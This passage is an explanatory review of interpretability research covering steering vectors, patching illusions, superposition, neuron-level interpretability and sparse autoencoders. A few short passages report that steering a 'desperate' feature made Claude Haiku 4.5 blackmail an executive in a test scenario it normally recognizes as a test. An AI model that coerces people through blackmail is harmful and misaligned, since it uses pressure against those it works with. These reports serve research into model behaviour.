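Later layers learned to process the activations that real text produces, and a large α can push the steered activation well outside that range. Normalization can also weaken the original content, whatever v stands for, because later layers read a vector rescaled to a fixed length. If h has length 10 and is perpendicular to v, α = 10 shrinks h's contribution to 71% of its former size, and α = 30 shrinks it to 32%. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe steering as a controlled form of damage to the model.

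Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output. A steering experiment therefore needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. If random vectors raised the blackmail rate as much as the "desperate" vector did, the increase would not be evidence of an effect specific to desperation.

Random vectors are a fairly weak control, though. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the directions that the later layers read, so it may have little effect where a vector for an unrelated concept would have a large one. Vectors for other concepts are therefore a stricter control. In the emotion experiments, the "desperate" and "calm" vectors had opposite effects, which general damage from steering would not easily explain.

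Even when steering works on average, it can fail on many individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's opinions and character. For each dataset, they computed a difference-in-means vector and added it at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured how the intended answer's score minus the other answer's score changed with strength. A positive slope means the vector shifts the model toward the intended answer.

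The slopes varied widely between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. An average slope can hide this. If half of the questions have a slope of 3 and half have a slope of −1, the average is still positive, at 1.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. In some datasets steering worked better when the intended answer was "A", and in others when it was "B". Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter stood for the intended answer, which should have kept a preference for either letter out of the vector. This did not prevent the bias because the bias was in how strongly the vector affected each answer, not in which answer the model preferred before steering.

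They suggested that some behaviours might resist steering because the datasets were too small, among other possible reasons. Later evidence makes small samples a less likely explanation. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors computed from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs in most of 36 similar datasets. The average is therefore usually stable, but steering can still fail because the average doesn't fit every question. The behaviour may have no single direction, or the model may treat it as several different behaviours.

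Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering vectors made from the original prompts mostly still worked on the new ones, but less well. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a drawback because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

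### Effects through unused pathways

An intervention can also succeed by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues show how with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third hidden value carries the input. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ would affect the output but is always zero.

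We can run the network on x = 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and replace the component along (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the one from a run on x = 5. The two components are 0.71 and 3.54, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. But the direction doesn't include h₃. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and uses it to change h₂, which doesn't depend on the input.

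They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". Swapping activations between sentences that list the names in opposite orders should make the model favour the wrong name. The researchers measured how much each swap reduced the preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared on average.

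Copying all 3,072 hidden values of the feed-forward part of layer 8 raised the preference for the right name by 8%. Copying only their component along a single direction, which the researchers had trained to produce the wrong name, reduced the preference by 46.7%. The matrix that follows has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions cannot affect its output. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions should have made little difference if the direction carried the order of the names, but the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

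Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the tiny network the distinction between real and unused directions depends on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation can exchange their roles. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that another group has disputed that the GPT-2 case involves a dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz themselves trace most such excesses to how researchers train the direction.

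Their argument begins with an approximation for small changes. Let Δ be the difference between the activations on the two inputs, and let w be the gradient, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. Swapping along a unit vector d then changes the output by

(w · d)(d · Δ)

These effects, summed over any full set of perpendicular directions, equal w · Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

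For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so the activations differ only in a coordinate that doesn't affect the output. Copying the whole activation has no effect. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71) has an effect of 0.5, and swapping along the perpendicular direction (0.71, −0.71) has an effect of −0.5. A training procedure that rewards larger effects will choose the first direction, even though the difference between the inputs doesn't affect the output at this point.

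Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the last residual-stream vector of Qwen2.5-0.5B to reverse the model's classification of film reviews. The direction changed the log odds three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, this factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the full replacement.

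Makelov and colleagues had argued that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to illusions than swaps inside feed-forward layers. They presented a trained direction in GPT-2's residual stream as a successful case and supported it with other evidence about the mechanism. But swapping along that direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, while swapping the whole vector reduced it by 123.6%, so this case also shows the kind of excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe.

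A difference in means avoids this problem because it is not optimized to have a large effect on the output. Steering still has a related weakness, because the effect of a freely chosen α has no natural baseline, whereas the effect of a swap can be compared with that of copying the whole activation.

### Steering compared with prompting

If a direction gives good control over a concept, steering with it should compare well with asking the model to include the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench*, using two layers each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from other researchers' descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which had been learned without labelled data. Methods that need labels learned from 144 examples per concept.

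The steered models answered ordinary instructions, and a language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall grade is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall grade of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall grade zero. A method therefore can't score well just by filling every answer with the concept. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on five of ten instructions and tested it on the other five.

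Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters. Among the methods that steer with a direction, only one that Wu and colleagues had designed themselves was competitive with these. It trains a single direction to both detect and produce the concept. Difference in means did worse, and sparse autoencoders did worse still. However, methods such as difference in means did best at detecting concepts in text, so a direction can be good for detecting a concept but poor for producing it.

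Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the sparse autoencoders' low scores were partly due to poor labels. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength for each feature separately, and said that Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all. In Gemma 2 9B, the features then steered about as well as LoRA, one of the fine-tuning methods in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting.

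Their concepts differed from those in AxBench, and prompting also scored higher on them, so part of the improvement may come from simpler concepts. But the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed on the grade for including the concept, which simpler concepts alone would not explain. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels. Jørgensen and Hansen noticed that the grading model sometimes gave answers a zero for the concept even when they clearly contained it.

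AxBench is mainly evidence about steering as a practical tool. Both results are weak evidence about whether the directions are real, because developers train models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage over steering, and because a direction that the model uses may still be a clumsy way to control it.

### Predicting which directions will steer

Two features can have similar labels, be active on the same texts and favour the same words, but differ in their effect on the model's answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. When asked for the colour of grass in one word, the model they studied activated two features that both seemed to stand for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it at "Green".

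The two features had different effects because they influence different later features. Goel and colleagues ranked these connections by the weights between features, adjusted for how often the features are active together. The feature that changed the answer was connected to later features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other, which had appeared inactive, was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes used on web pages. This suggested that it would matter when the model was asked for such a code. The model normally answered 00FF00 when asked for the hex value of green, but suppressing this feature changed the answer to 0000FF, which is blue.

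To test whether such connections help in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. In the table, 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position of the right feature |
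|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it favours | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the usual descriptions, the ranking was barely better than guessing. Connections improved it only slightly, and ten groups are a small sample.

They applied the same idea to the blackmail scenario, this time with Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed to stand for desperation, but only one of them made the model blackmail the executive when added. It was connected to features for experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the rest were connected to features for discussing it.

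## Superposition and the dispute over individual neurons

The concept directions in the studies so far do not line up with the model's own coordinates, so researchers had to search for them. They would not need to search if each neuron, a hidden value in a feed-forward layer, stood for one concept, but early evidence was against this. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For the language model GPT-2, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons.

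Researchers call a neuron with several seemingly unrelated uses polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook from October, still describes the consensus as being that researchers must move beyond the neuron as a unit. That autumn, several groups argued that this consensus is wrong about neurons.

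### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks for which they knew the right answer, because they had invented the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into d numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

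h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes the squared error on each feature, weighted by the importance the experimenters assigned to that feature.

A network with five features and two dimensions stored more features as they became sparser. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and left out the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU stored only the most important features at every level of sparsity. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved much the same way, and the less important features were the first to share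 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also found features arranged as triangles and tetrahedra.

A single dimension is enough to see why sparsity matters. Let two equally important features have the directions 1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The network rebuilds x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, both values come out right. If x₂ is 0.5 as well, h is only 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 and 0. The alternative is to store x₁ perfectly and always guess the average for x₂. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average errors are

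sharing the dimension: p²/3

storing one feature: p/3 − p²/4

At p = 1, sharing gives an error of 0.33 and storing one feature gives 0.08. At p = 0.2, sharing gives 0.013 and storing one feature gives 0.057. Sharing has the lower error when p is below 4/7. It causes errors only when both features are present, and as p falls, that becomes rare much faster than either feature does.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If all the directions have length 1, a feature at full strength gives each of its two neighbours a false reading of 0.31. The other two get −0.81, which the ReLU removes. Adding a constant of −0.31 would remove the false readings of 0.31 too, but would also lower every true reading by 0.31. Elhage and colleagues call such false readings interference.

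*Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks trained to calculate the absolute values of features in superposition. The results suggested that a real network might be a noisy imitation of a much larger and sparser one. But the paper calls it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. The toy features are independent, whereas concepts in real text often come in related groups.

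### How many features fit

The largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288. At that width, two random unit vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/√12,288 ≈ 0.009. Suppose 100 features are active, each with strength 1 and a random direction. A reading along some other direction picks up about 0.009 from each. Because the signs are random, these contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically

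√(100 / 12,288) ≈ 0.09

A feature of strength 1 is easy to distinguish from that interference. With 10,000 active features, the interference would be about 0.9, and the reading would be nearly useless. The width therefore puts a fairly tight limit on how many features can be active at once, but a much looser one on how many the model can store.

A standard argument about random vectors guarantees at least exp(d t²/4) directions in d dimensions such that no two have a cosine above t or below −t. For a width of 12,288, this gives:

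| Largest cosine allowed | Directions guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 2,200 |
| 0.08 | about 350 million |
| 0.10 | about 22 trillion |

The 2,200 directions in the top row are fewer than the 12,288 that can be exactly perpendicular, so the argument shows no gain at that tolerance. A slightly higher tolerance allows more features than anyone would expect a language model to need.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng calculated how much width a model needs for a linear probe to read every feature to within a fixed error. If there are n features and at most k are active at once, a width proportional to k² log n is enough. This is close to the minimum, which grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(n/k). A nonlinear decoder needs a width of only about k log(n/k). In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

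The k² arises because the probes must work for every possible combination of k features. In the worst combination, all the interference has the same sign, so 100 features contribute 100 × 0.009 = 0.9 instead of 0.09. Keeping k/√d small requires a width that grows with k², while keeping √(k/d) small requires one that grows with k. A model only has to handle combinations that occur in text, so the worst case may be too pessimistic, although related features tend to occur together. The bounds also leave out constant factors, so they don't give a number for any particular model.

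Garg, Kleinberg and Peng add that each feature's direction only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes, not to their directions. For example, "cat" could lie along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6). The probes (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) recover the two features without interference, although the directions are only 37° apart. This is one more reason not to infer much from the angles between concept directions.

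Multidimensional features use more of the capacity. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proves that a model can still store exponentially many of them, but if all are two-dimensional, the exponent in the guaranteed number is about a quarter of what it is for one-dimensional features. The proven upper limit is far higher, so the actual reduction could be smaller.

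All of this shows that superposition is possible, but not that language models use it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that superposition is still a hypothesis for large models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that it occurs, and sparse autoencoders (discussed in the next section) can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### Why neurons are a natural unit

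A neuron is more likely than a coordinate of the residual stream to have a meaning of its own, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45° so that one of them points along (1, −1), the same vector has coordinates (1.41, 0), and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Rotating the neurons' axes therefore changes what the layer computes, whereas the residual stream has no preferred axes in principle.

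In trained models, however, a few of the stream's coordinates often take much larger values than the rest. The most likely cause is the training procedure. Adam, the usual optimizer, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. If the gradient for two parameters is consistently (3, 0.1), Adam takes steps of about equal size in both, and it would move in a different direction if the coordinates were rotated. Normalization also applies a learned scale to each coordinate. Neither Adam nor normalization gives the coordinates a meaning, so they are weaker reasons to study single coordinates than the ReLU is to study single neurons.

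Even where preferred axes exist, features may not line up with them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, which lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features and so look polysemantic, but there are no more features than neurons, and the features don't interfere with each other. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The other two are representing features nonlinearly and representing combinations without having separate features.

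The toy model's ReLU acts on the reconstructed features, not on the compressed vector h, so h resembles a residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues did find both polysemantic and single-purpose neurons in their toy networks, but which kind is more common in a large model is an empirical question.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features as units for explaining a simple behaviour, subject-verb agreement. In a sentence that opens "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the main verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Using four kinds of such sentences, they looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for how much Llama 3.1 8B prefers the right verb form to the wrong one. They picked the units on 300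 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested them on 40 others.

The test replaces the activation of every unit outside the circuit with that unit's average. If the model's preference for the right form remains, the circuit is faithful. The reverse test replaces the units in the circuit instead, which should eliminate the preference. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly and did as well as sparse autoencoder features.

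Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the output of the feed-forward layer after its second matrix, which is already in the coordinates of the residual stream, instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times as large. The method for choosing neurons also made a difference. Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by a gradient computed with the nonlinear steps held fixed. With an older method, integrated gradients, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

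They also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with large effects, they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

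The agreement test gives little evidence about how many functions each neuron has, because a circuit can consist of 200 neurons that each do ten other things in other texts. Selecting 23 of 257 neurons by hand also favours neurons that fit a readable explanation. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### One main job

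Nick Cammarata went much further in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread over a group of dog neurons. They supposed that the network was storing "car" where it wouldn't interfere, for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published example.

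He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the improved version. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts. For example, it had one neuron for all cars, while a larger network had several for different kinds. This is the strongest part of the argument, because superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

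Cammarata's alternative explanation is that neurons develop new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its uses unrelated. If this explanation is right, each use should be a short step from an earlier one, whereas under superposition the best candidates for sharing a neuron are things that rarely occur together, since they rarely interfere.

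Neurons may explain older image models less well. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The two findings are compatible because AlexNet lacks the improvements that Cammarata credits for clean neurons.

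For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which, like many current models, has gated neurons. Each neuron takes two dot products with the residual stream, passes one through a smooth variant of the ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two signs poles, and they often respond to different things. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

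Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one job. His 90% includes poles with smaller, related jobs. For example, one neuron activates most strongly on text about the *Titanic* and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines, which could be counted as one job or several. Some of its apparent extra jobs turned out to be predictions that "boat" comes next, which his tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples were small.

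A generous reader can find a link between almost any two uses of a neuron, so a count of such links is weak evidence unless they could have been predicted. Tracking neurons through training gives better evidence because it shows whether each new use developed from an earlier one.

### Strong and weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper, replaces some of these judgements with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model raised its loss by 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

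Researchers counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouping the cases by these connections. Most neurons had either a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. This standard differs from checking whether the texts that activate a neuron share a topic, because two unrelated topics count as one function if the neuron does the same thing with both. Some neurons were still polysemantic by this standard.

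AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because an overly broad description, such as "places in the western United States" for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, would probably still do well. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and substitute activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which would be difficult if the descriptions were vague.

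inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the sparsity test to 23 open models. For each, they measured how many neurons it has to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, the share fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. But the number rose:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
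|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

They also objected to how Tigges and colleagues had counted neurons. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they had also left intact the model's shared expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all active neurons together lowers the proportion needed to 12%.

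The router may also make the neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts tokens before they reach an expert, so each neuron there receives a narrower range of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't repeated this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token's identity.

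This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, since a model could have 286,000 active neurons per token, each with a clear role. But a complete account of how a model processes one token involves more neurons in larger models, even though a smaller share of their neurons is active.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a separate doubt, about the texts. A description that fits ordinary documents may fail on jailbreaks, gibberish, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Those are also the cases in which a developer would most want to predict what the model will do. Leaving out weak activations has a similar risk, because a small rise in average loss could conceal a large one on rare inputs.

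### What a neuron adds to the stream

The early failures came mostly from describing neurons by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, also looked at the neurons' outputs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which links directions in the stream to vocabulary tokens.

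One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributes "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. The two subjects are unrelated, so the neuron is polysemantic when classified by its inputs. But its output has a single function, supplying the name, which doesn't require distinguishing between them. Whether the neuron supports the older view or the newer one therefore depends on whether it is classified by its inputs or its output.

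Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This bears on superposition because a neuron's vector is fixed. If a neuron served both "cat" and "car", it would add some of each whenever it activated, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. The result suggests that such mixed vectors are rare, but it depends on the lens, which may miss anything a neuron adds that no single token matches well.

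Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were spread out but readable, in that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained steering vectors did.

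### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggested how both sides could be partly right. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so it needs compression more. Compressing both would cause too much interference, and correcting that interference would probably take more resources than the compression saved. She adds that a method for splitting a model's parameters into components found fewer active components than neurons in the feed-forward layers, so there is little reason for several components to share a neuron.

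On this view, the 2026 results weaken one part of the superposition account, the claim that a typical neuron in a large model is an arbitrary mixture of unrelated concepts. They don't affect the toy model, whose features are known, or the calculations of capacity. If the results are right, they make superposition in the stream more likely. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons and a stream width of 4,096, or 112 neurons for every dimension. At most 4,096 of the neurons' output vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so unless a great many neurons are redundant, the directions of the concepts they add must overlap.

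This overlap would also affect the neurons that read from the stream. Each would activate weakly because of interference from concepts unrelated to its function. If most weak activations are interference of this kind, Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues are right to disregard them. But the loss rises when researchers remove weak activations, so at least some carry information that the model uses. Nobody has yet shown how much of the rest is noise.

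## Finding directions without labels using sparse autoencoders

If the residual stream holds directions for far more concepts than it has dimensions, nobody can find them all by collecting labelled examples for one concept at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from activations alone. Researchers then work out what each direction stands for.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

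An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model, whose own parameters stay fixed. Let x be an activation (h in earlier sections) with d coordinates, and let n be the number of features, usually many times larger than d. The encoder computes a strength for every feature:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

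x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

A sparse autoencoder is a trainable version of the claim that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant vector. Column i of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength, and b_dec is the constant vector. Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc acts as a probe for one feature, and it can differ from the direction the decoder adds for that feature.

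Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty, equal to the sum of the feature strengths times a constant λ. Without this penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could rebuild every activation perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. Training with the penalty leads to reconstructions that use only a few features each. Halving all the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers either keep the directions at length 1 or include their lengths in the penalty.

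As an invented example, take d = 2 and three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), which turn out to stand for French, food and computer code. Let the encoder rows equal these directions, b_dec be (1, 1), every entry of b_enc be −0.5, and λ be 1. The activation is (4, 1.3). Subtracting b_dec leaves (3, 0.3), and the encoder computes:

| Step | French | Food | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
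| Dot product with (3, 0.3) | 3 | 0.3 | −2.04 |
| After adding −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.2 | −2.54 |
| After the ReLU | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3.5, 1). The error is (0.5, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.34, and the loss is 0.34 + 2.5 = 2.84.

The SAE reduces the activation to "French, at strength 2.5". It drops the weak reading for food, which could be interference or a slight real presence, and it sets French too low. A strength of 3 would cut the squared error to 0.09 but raise the loss to 3.09. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, and it happens because the penalty applies to the strengths of the features rather than the number of active features.

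Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided shrinkage with a top-k SAE, which has no penalty and no b_enc. The encoder keeps the k largest dot products and sets the rest to zero. In the example, with k = 1, French has a strength of 3 and the reconstruction is (4, 1). The researcher chooses the number of active features directly, but a full stop gets as many as a word in a difficult sentence. JumpReLU, another common variant, has a learned threshold for each feature and leaves strengths above it unchanged, so the number of active features can vary from token to token, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

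### Naming the features

A newly trained feature is identified only by a number. To label it, a person reads the texts on which it is strongest, guesses what they have in common, and tests the guess on other texts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this with a feature that was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It was also active on the same bug in two other programming languages, but not on the same typo in English prose. Division by zero and other faults activated it too, so they concluded that it represented errors in code. When they held the feature at a high value, the model reported an error in a correct program. When they held it at a large negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug.

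Millions of features are too many to describe by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions. Usually, a model reads texts that activate the feature to different degrees, along with some that don't, and writes a description. It then uses the description to estimate how strongly the feature activates on new texts. The description's score is the rank correlation between the estimated and true activations. For a few features, Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the description fit each of about 1,000 activating texts per feature, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit).

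As with neurons, an overly broad description can score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was labelled "stop" but was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Grading a label only on texts that activate the feature misses this kind of mistake. Average scores can also mislead. In an extreme case, nearly all the features could stand for particular pairs of neighbouring tokens, while a few unintelligible ones did most of the reconstruction. The average score would still be excellent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

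### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an Anthropic team trained SAEs on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons and found features for things such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. Lee and colleagues recount that another group found interpretable features in Pythia-70M, a small open model, including one for words beginning with "w". It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used in practice.

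Templeton and colleagues answered this in May 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through it:

| | Smallest SAE | Middle SAE | Largest SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1.0 million | 4.2 million | 33.6 million |
| Share never active in 10 million tokens | 2% | 35% | 65% |
| Features for San Francisco | 1 | 2 | 11 |

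On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Most features did not duplicate a neuron. In a random sample, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

The best-known feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the texts that activated it most strongly mentioned the bridge. It was also the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language the researchers tried. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic also built a demonstration around the feature, *Golden Gate Claude*, whose answers kept returning to the bridge.

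*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had themselves reported that the feature also activated weakly on other landmarks and similar bridges. They considered this a minor problem because strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. Researchers also disagree about whether a neuron's weak activations count towards what it represents. Labelling a neuron or a feature from its strongest examples does not settle that question.

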